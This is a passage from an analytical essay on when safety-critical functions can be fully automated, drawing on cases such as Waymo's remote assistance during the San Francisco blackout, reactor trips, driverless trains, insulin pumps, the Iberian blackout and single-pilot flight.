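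In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their agents intervene, but Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on the time its agents spend per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents spent at most about 1 minute and 46 seconds per ride on average. Most of the driving clearly happened without them, so Waymo probably had more than enough agents for an ordinary day.

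Signal delay is a smaller constraint than the time an agent needs to think. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half the agents work in the Philippines. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres during the half-second round trip to a centre abroad. That would matter a great deal if the agent were steering, but it hardly affects an agent answering a question about a stationary car.

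### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car stays stopped until the agent answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks as a precaution early in its service. The checks had worked well enough in smaller outages.

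Waymo (2026) later gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state bodies that regulate robotaxis. According to Waymo's account, its cars had few problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or bring them back. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic.

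City agencies describe a worse evening. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews on two calls, one to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, presumably because cars leaving the area still had to cross dark junctions.

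Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the rules, and they differ in places. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city counted at least four. The city admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The two disagree more sharply about what should follow. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them in joint exercises.

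Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for each individual car, since stopping to check is sensible when the right action is unclear. But the software's designers also chose the rule for when a car should send a request, and that rule depended on an agent being free.

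### When every car needs help at once

Remote help can run out quickly. Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city and 20 agents, close to Waymo's worldwide ratio. Each agent takes a minute to handle a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every two hours on average, which makes about seven a minute across the fleet. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in three months, so a manager looking at records from ordinary days would conclude that 20 agents were plenty.

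Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. Requests start arriving at 80 a minute. After ten minutes about 380 cars are standing still, and the queue stops growing only because stationary cars don't send new requests. Once it has settled, each car gets an answer every 40 minutes:

cars ÷ answers per minute = minutes driving + minutes standing

800 ÷ 20 = 10 + 30

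At any moment, 600 of the 800 cars are blocking a junction or waiting near one. Doubling the number of agents would still leave 400 stationary. The company would need at least 73 agents to keep up, nearly four times as many as it has.

The figures are invented and exaggerate what happened in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the cause was similar. All the cars ran the same software, so many needed help at once when they met the same unusual condition. The manager mistakenly assumes that requests are independent, just as Daini's designers assumed that no single event would disable every cooling loop. The expired leases at AWS caused the same kind of overload, with servers rather than cars making the requests.

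Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. After an earthquake, remote agents might face more requests for help with fewer working connections. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

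Shared software also makes a fleet easier to repair. After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would send fewer of these requests. Marking the region is a structural revision because it gives the cars a variable they lacked before. In the example, if this cut each car's requests to one per hour of driving, the original 20 agents could handle them. They would still need about 50 minutes to clear the existing queue, unless the update also released the waiting cars.

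### When stopping is not a safe state

Companies often design their cars to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if the cars can't contact an agent in time. Whether that is safe depends on where the car stops and who needs the road. A car stopped in a side street can usually wait for help, but one stopped in front of an ambulance is already causing harm. In San Francisco, the passengers in a stationary car may have been safe while a patient elsewhere waited for an ambulance.

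Stopping may also be safe for one machine but unsafe when hundreds do it at once. Drivers can get past a single stopped car at a junction, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut. Someone may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

Some safe states last only a limited time. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic drained their batteries while idling and blocked the road for hours. A remote agent can't get a car with a flat battery out of the way, so a problem that someone could have solved from a desk then requires a person on the street. Shutting down the reactors at Fukushima Daini likewise gave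 the staff only a few days.

People on the street can step in, but they usually have other work to do. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand after the December power cut. At a hearing in March, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too heavily on emergency workers to move its disabled cars.

### When the engineers' correction fails

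An engineering team can also revise a model wrongly, and its mistake then reaches every car. In May 2026 Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. The company paused freeway rides, took corrective measures and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active freeway closure south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

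On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the other state regulator, banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the department found the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and suspended freeway rides in every city.

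Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of error. Agents respond to requests, and software that classifies a closed lane as open would not normally send one. The cars failed the first half of the time condition because they didn't detect the problem and so never entered a safe state.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier correction, a 2025 software update, failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the update.

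None of this shows that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). But most of that driving was ordinary, so the average reveals little about a rare situation in which every car makes the same mistake.

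In late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). While the company worked on a remedy for the problem with closed lanes, it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the car again had a person in it who could adapt within seconds.

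## Which functions can be automated fully?

Most decisions about automation concern individual functions, since hardly anybody automates a whole system at once. A function is fully automated if its safety doesn't depend on anyone acting during operation. When Waymo suspended its freeway rides, for example, its driverless taxis kept working on other roads. Similarly, a nuclear plant has a control room crew around the clock, but its reactor will shut itself down if the pressure climbs too high.

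### Lists and levels

Engineers call the choice between people and machines for each task function allocation. The best-known method goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, in which Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing several things at once. A designer who follows the list gives each task to whichever does it better.

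The list is out of date, since machines now recognise many patterns better than people do. But even an up-to-date list compares people and machines one task at a time. A designer who automates every task that suits a machine may leave the operator with what Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator might have to start the plant, type in batch numbers, reset a pump that sticks and take over in an emergency. The routine tasks do little to prepare him for an emergency.

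Bainbridge also warns against building into machines one of the human strengths on such lists, the tendency of overworked people to get gradually worse before they fail altogether. An operator would find it hard to notice a machine failing in this way.

Another approach grades the amount of automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined this in 2000 by grading four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision warning system on an airliner, for example, may do the first three stages and leave the pilot to fly the manoeuvre. Designers can use these scales to describe an arrangement clearly, but they still have to work out whether it is safe.

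### Six questions for a designer

Leveson's argument suggests better criteria, because it identifies what a person is there to do. A designer who is thinking of removing the person from a function can ask:

1. **Are the design assumptions few, and can the machine check them while it runs?** A lift depends on a handful of conditions that sensors can test. A car in city traffic depends on a great many, and nobody has written them all down.
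2. **Is there time for a person to help?** Someone who needs 30 seconds to understand a problem can't prevent a harm that arrives in four.
3. **Is there a safe state?** If the machine can stop and wait, engineers elsewhere can do the diagnosis.
4. **Will a failure be visible?** An operator can't correct a hidden failure, and engineers can't learn from it either.
5. **Does the task need structural revision?** In a place that changes a lot, somebody will eventually have to add a cause that the designers left out.
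6. **Does locking people out create a hazard?** The brake lock at Warsaw did.

The answers can conflict. An aircraft close to the ground has no safe state to wait in, which favours keeping a pilot, but trouble may develop too fast for the pilot to help. Bainbridge's rule for the worst of these conflicts is that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Designers easily forget this option when they argue only about whether a person or a machine should be in charge.

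For slower failures, her advice depends on the time available. Manual shutdown is good enough if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. With less time, operators can sometimes gain a little more by using responses they have practised until they are automatic. If the response needs more separate actions than a person can complete in time, the machine has to do some of them.

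*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) adds a practical condition from the nuclear industry, which Bye calls confinement. He describes a machine-learning program that controlled the level of a tank at a chemical plant where a conventional controller wouldn't work. If such a program has only a few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it thoroughly for that one job, and separate safety systems can limit the damage if it fails anyway. Safety then depends on those systems, so nobody has to prove the program is always right.

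Bye also believes that people will always have a role in round-the-clock safety work, because some design assumptions won't hold. That reason is Leveson's first premise, and it doesn't imply that every function needs a person. Bye thinks an unattended reactor might be acceptable somewhere remote, such as the moon, where the worst accident would harm few or no people.

### A test with three probabilities

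Some arithmetic shows how the answers combine. Let *p* be the chance, each time the function operates, that conditions break the design assumptions. Let *q* be the chance that a person then recovers the situation, and *r* the chance that a person intervenes wrongly when the automation would have been fine. If all the harms are equally bad, keeping the person is safer when

*p* × *q* > (1 − *p*) × *r*

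This is the same sum that an operator faces when deciding whether to depart from a procedure, but here the designer is deciding whether to have an operator at all. Suppose *p* is 0.0001 and *r* is 0.00001. In a million uses, the results would be roughly:

| | If *q* = 0.5 | If *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Times the assumptions fail | 100 | 100 |
| Harms the person prevents | 50 | 5 |
| Harms the person causes | 10 | 10 |
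| Effect of keeping the person | 40 fewer harms | 5 more harms |

The break-even value of *q* is about 0.1. If engineers improve the automation until *p* is 0.00001, the assumptions fail ten times in a million uses. Even a person who recovered every time would then prevent only ten harms, the same number that wrong interventions cause.

In practice *q* will probably fall too. If the function operates 10,000 times a year, an operator who used to see a real misfit about once a year now sees one about once a decade, and so gets less practice and has more reason to trust the machine. Engineers also tend to fix the familiar faults first, so those that remain are stranger and harder to diagnose. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

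The test relies on the designers' estimate of *p*, how often their assumptions will fail. By Leveson's first premise, designers are likely to be wrong about their own assumptions, so this estimate deserves little trust. If the true value were 0.001, ten times higher than they thought, the person with a *q* of only 0.05 would be worth keeping. Experience improves the estimate, but slowly, because a common statistical rule sets the upper limit on *p* at about 3 divided by the number of trouble-free uses. A designer would need 30,000 such uses to be reasonably sure that *p* was below 0.0001. Even then, the figure would apply only while conditions stayed the same. Past restarts at Moerdijk, for example, could not have revealed what the new catalyst would do.

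### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor trip drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. It does well on nearly all six questions. It relies on a few assumptions that technicians can test: the sensors read correctly, the breakers open and the rods fall. The reactor can stay shut down safely as long as something removes the leftover heat. Bainbridge gives the pressurised water reactor as an example of a process that can fail too fast for people to respond. Many regulators don't let designers rely on operators during the first 10 to 30 minutes of an accident.

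The automatic reactor trip has failed, though. On 25 February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the protection system detected low water in a steam generator and sent the trip signal, but neither of the two breakers opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. Investigators found that the same breakers had failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

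In 1999, analysts at the national laboratory in Idaho calculated that a common type of reactor trip system would fail about 20 times in a million demands by itself, but only five or six times if operators could also trip the reactor by hand. The manual trip is therefore worth having, even though the design doesn't depend on it. An unnecessary trip stops the plant generating electricity for a day or two but rarely endangers anyone.

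Letting people cancel a safety function is riskier than letting them start it. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Because their instruments suggested that the system was too full, the operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core partly melted. A good rule for such functions is to let people start them but make them hard to stop.

The trip is still not a good place for AI. Bye notes that engineers protect these systems with analogue backups, different types of equipment and formal mathematical methods, and that the nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in them. An AI developer might be pleased with answers that are right 94 per cent of the time, but nuclear control needs failure rates closer to one in a million.

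### Pulling up before the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out after a hard turn drained the blood from their heads. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is seconds away, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

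In 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots. The Air Force and the manufacturer both have an interest in that number, but the evidence for it is better than for most recoveries by human pilots. The flight recorder shows a jet diving at the ground with nobody correcting it, which leaves little doubt that it would have crashed.

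The designers wanted the system, in order of priority, to avoid endangering the aircraft, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent a crash. It therefore acts so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. The function can be fully automated because it is narrow. The pilot still flies the aircraft and makes all other decisions. The system depends on an accurate map and position, so it offers little protection against a new radio mast that isn't in its data.

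### Trains without drivers

Driverless metros have run since the early 1980s. The International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities in 2018. A metro suits full automation because its builders control the surroundings. The track is fenced or underground, many stations have platform doors that keep people off it, and a train can usually stop safely. Serious accidents have been rare on these lines, but this is partly due to newer signals and the platform doors. The accident record therefore doesn't show how removing drivers, by itself, affects safety.

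On 1 June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres behind it, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A wire that carried the direction command had broken. The motor controller was programmed to keep the previous direction if it received no new command, so the train continued in the direction it had been going when it arrived. At a typical acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it would have taken about seven seconds to reach the buffers. A driver would have felt the train move the wrong way almost at once and could probably have stopped it.

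A person on board doesn't always help. In June 2009 a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into a stationary train, killing nine people, including the operator in the front cab. The track circuit that should have detected the stationary train had been faulty for days, and nothing in the cab showed this. The operator applied the emergency brake when she saw the train ahead, but it was too late. The failure was not visible to her until the last few seconds, whereas the one in Yokohama would have been obvious to anyone on board.

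Driving is also only part of a train driver's job. If smoke fills a tunnel, someone has to decide whether the train should go on to the next station or the passengers should get out and walk, and the right choice may depend on where the fire is. Driverless lines have fully automated the driving, but they leave emergencies like this to staff in a control centre and others who can reach the train.

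### Insulin with and without meals

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the insulin dose every few minutes. Users of a hybrid closed-loop system still have to enter their meals, which a fully closed-loop system doesn't require.

Meals are hard for the software because injected insulin acts slowly. It may take an hour to reach its full effect, whereas glucose starts to rise within about 15 minutes of eating. If the software waits for the sensor to show the rise, it responds too late, and it can't take back a dose that turns out to be too large. The user knows about lunch beforehand and can tell the software sooner than any sensor could. This has little to do with revising the software's model, since the model already includes meals.

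In 2023 Goran Petrovski and colleagues reported on a trial in which 34 teenagers used the same hybrid insulin system for three months. Those who counted the carbohydrate in each meal kept their glucose in the target range 80 per cent of the time. Those who only chose from a few preset meal sizes managed 73.5 per cent, so the software made up for most, but not all, of the missing detail.

Fully closed-loop systems help most where the alternative works poorly. Charlotte Boughton and colleagues tested one in 26 adults with type 1 diabetes who struggled to control their glucose. Their glucose was in range 50 per cent of the time with the system, compared with 36 per cent with an ordinary pump and sensor. In a similar trial of 26 adults with type 2 diabetes, whose glucose is usually easier to steady, the figures were 66 per cent with the closed loop and 32 per cent with standard treatment. The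 trials were small and lasted only weeks, but they suggest that whether to automate the meal dose depends partly on who would otherwise do it. Someone who counts carbohydrate carefully has a higher *q* and a lower *r* than someone who often forgets.

Under both systems, the user also has to change the thin tube into the skin if it gets blocked. A blockage stops the pump from delivering insulin, even if the software increases the dose, and the user may become dangerously ill within hours. Software can raise an alarm but can't replace the tube.

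### Voltage control and the Iberian blackout

At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage rose too high and power plants disconnected to protect themselves. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. Under the Spanish rules of the time, wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to the power they generated:

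reactive power absorbed = fixed ratio × power generated

The formula doesn't contain the voltage, so these plants had no feedback from the quantity that mattered. If the ratio were one to five, a plant that cut its output by 500 megawatts would absorb 100 units less reactive power, and the voltage would rise further, however high it already was. A plant in voltage control mode follows a different rule:

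reactive power absorbed = gain × (voltage − target voltage)

Grid operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, staff switched these by hand, and about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected at 12:32. The voltage then began to rise. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16, and 928 more in the next two seconds. Each loss left less equipment absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid, only 22 seconds after the first of these trips, which was too little time for operators to connect the remaining reactors.

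Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the automatic defence plans mainly covered a shortage of generation, in which the frequency falls and the system cuts off some customers. The plans worked as designed but could not stop a collapse that started with high voltage. Other automation made the collapse worse by disconnecting some plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

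By Bainbridge's rule, the fast part of voltage control needs an automatic response, which it already has in many places. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that the French operator switches about half of its equivalent equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched themselves in quick succession during a seven-second fault, which helped prevent a collapse. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and both have a stake in who is blamed for the blackout, as does the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its reactors had worked correctly and that static equipment can't replace the continuous control that power plants should have provided.

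The two positions are compatible, since a grid can need both. Accounts differ on how firmly the investigators called for automatic reactors. Power Magazine lists the reactors as a plain recommendation, while Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) says the investigators asked for detailed analysis and, where appropriate, a common European approach. Some caution is reasonable because, as EPRI points out, badly planned automatic switching can itself produce abnormal voltages.

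Under a rule change in Spain, wind and solar plants that qualify have adjusted their reactive power in response to real-time signals from the grid operator since 17 March 2026 (*Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control*, pv magazine, 2026). By the end of October, the scheme covered 15 gigawatts, about 46 per cent of the capacity that could take part (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*).

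People still had an important job in the hours before the collapse, when there was time to think, but they had mixed success. Operators damped two episodes of oscillation that morning by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. They also disconnected some reactors while the voltage was low, minutes before they needed them. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning, and suggests that so many changes can make it hard to keep track of the system's state. It adds that experienced operators built their mental models on an older kind of grid, which had more large spinning generators and gave more warning before a failure.

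The operators did notice one danger, a shortage of plants in the south that could control voltage, which they discussed in recordings that Endesa supplied. They also said that the market's order of dispatch, which runs the cheapest plants first, was an obstacle to starting more. EPRI could not tell whether they thought they had the authority to override it. If they didn't, being able to revise a process model was of little use. A better allocation would have machines handle the last minute and give people clear authority to start extra plants hours earlier.

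### One pilot instead of two

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and perhaps later having only one pilot for the whole flight. Both proposals keep at least one pilot on board, but the manufacturers would have to automate, or do without, the second pilot's work, which is largely checking the first.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on both ideas. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently show that single-pilot cruising is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its main concerns were incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. The conclusion is based on missing evidence and doesn't show how much more dangerous single-pilot cruising would be.

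*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a proposal to have one pilot fly alone for two hours or more at a time. Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before they take control. Earlier studies suggest that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The crew of Air France flight 447 had less than five minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea, so a sleeping colleague would be of little help in a similar emergency.

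The researchers also ran simulator experiments, including one in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. A pilot flying alone handled a medical emergency in the cabin and at first chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake was discovered when the second pilot returned. In another experiment, crews handled an engine fire no worse when one of them had been resting, but they said it was hard to work as a team again afterwards, and the pilots who flew alone reported being bored. Few pilots took part, so the lack of a measurable difference is only weak evidence that letting one pilot rest is safe.

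Single-pilot flying does badly on three of the six questions. An aircraft in flight has no safe state to wait in, a pilot may be incapacitated without showing it, and a lone pilot may have to revise a model with nobody to question the first explanation. Flying with one pilot also raises *r*. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. EASA therefore wants any future cockpit to protect against security threats and monitor the pilot's alertness. It wants manufacturers to prove these technologies first on flights with two pilots. Rutten and colleagues could not assess some of the manufacturers' planned systems because the companies had not provided details.

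### The lock at Warsaw

The lock on the Airbus A320's thrust reversers delayed the braking at Warsaw in 1993, but it guarded against the reversers deploying in flight. In 1991 a reverser deployed by itself on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died.

The A320's software treated the aircraft as landed when both main landing gear legs carried enough weight. The pilots expected a crosswind and correctly touched down with one wing low. The thrust reversers and the panels that reduce the wings' lift deployed only after the second leg settled, about nine seconds after the first. The wheel brakes took several seconds more to work on the wet runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. The software's rule was only one cause, because the aircraft was also landing too fast and with a tailwind.

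There is a good case for locking the reverser without giving pilots an override, because the two possible errors do very unequal harm. Multiplying each side of the test by the harm at stake accounts for this difference. Suppose a wrongly locked reverser kills two people and one that a pilot wrongly deploys in flight kills 200. An override would then save lives only if pilots used it correctly more than a hundred times for every time they misused it.

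The designers mistakenly relied on a poor sign that the aircraft was on the ground. Engineers later reduced the weight that each landing-gear leg had to carry, so that the system would recognise a gentle or lopsided landing. They can also lock only some devices. Braking the wheels in the air risks little more than a burst tyre on landing, so there is much less reason to lock the wheel brakes than the thrust reversers.

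### Reopening the decision

Both the Warsaw lock and the Spanish defence plans rested on an assumption that later failed. A company that automates a function fully has all the more reason to write down its assumptions and watch them, as Leveson advises, since nobody at the controls will notice when one fails. For four of the functions above, it could look for these signs:

| Function | Assumption | Sign that it is failing |
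|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | The breakers open on an automatic signal | After any trip, manual ones included, the records show a signal but no movement |
| Driverless train | The motors turn in the commanded direction | A train moves even a metre the wrong way |
| Insulin delivery | The insulin gets into the body | Glucose keeps rising after several doses |
| Voltage control | Plants stay connected while the voltage is within limits | One disconnects on an ordinary day |

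All these signs can appear before anyone comes to harm, and Spain had such warnings before its blackout in April 2025. EPRI describes repeated breaches of the voltage limits and frequent disconnections. At about 10.30 on the morning of the blackout, high voltage disconnected some large customers, but operators did not move the grid to a more cautious state. EPRI refers to the normalisation of deviance, in which people stop reacting to violations because earlier ones did no damage. The investigators now want grid operators to examine every unexpected disconnection, even when nothing else goes wrong.

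Post and colleagues recommend reviewing assumptions about how people will use a system both on a schedule and whenever a signal suggests that the safety case needs revising. Scheduled reviews catch slow changes that never trigger an alarm. The Spanish regulator made its temporary grid measures indefinite in January 2026, but it must review them within a year (El Español, *La CNMC aprueba que las medidas temporales del sistema eléctrico pasen a*, 2026).

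Each human intervention provides evidence about *q* and *r* if someone later works out what the automation would have done alone. Otherwise the person can hide the machine's failures, as the operator did at Salem. EASA's plan to test new cockpit technology on two-pilot flights could produce this evidence before an airline removes a pilot. The evidence might also show that the person rarely helps and sometimes does damage, which would be a reason to automate further.

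A review is of limited use if the company can't act on the result. After the 2009 collision, Washington's operators drove the trains by hand for 15 years, until automatic operation began to return in late 2024. The Yokohama line put drivers on its trains within days and went back to driverless running about three months later, once engineers had changed the design. Both could switch to manual driving because the trains still had driving controls and the staff knew how to use them. Some newer robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so if an assumption fails, their owners can restrict where the cars go or take them off the road, but can't put a driver back in.
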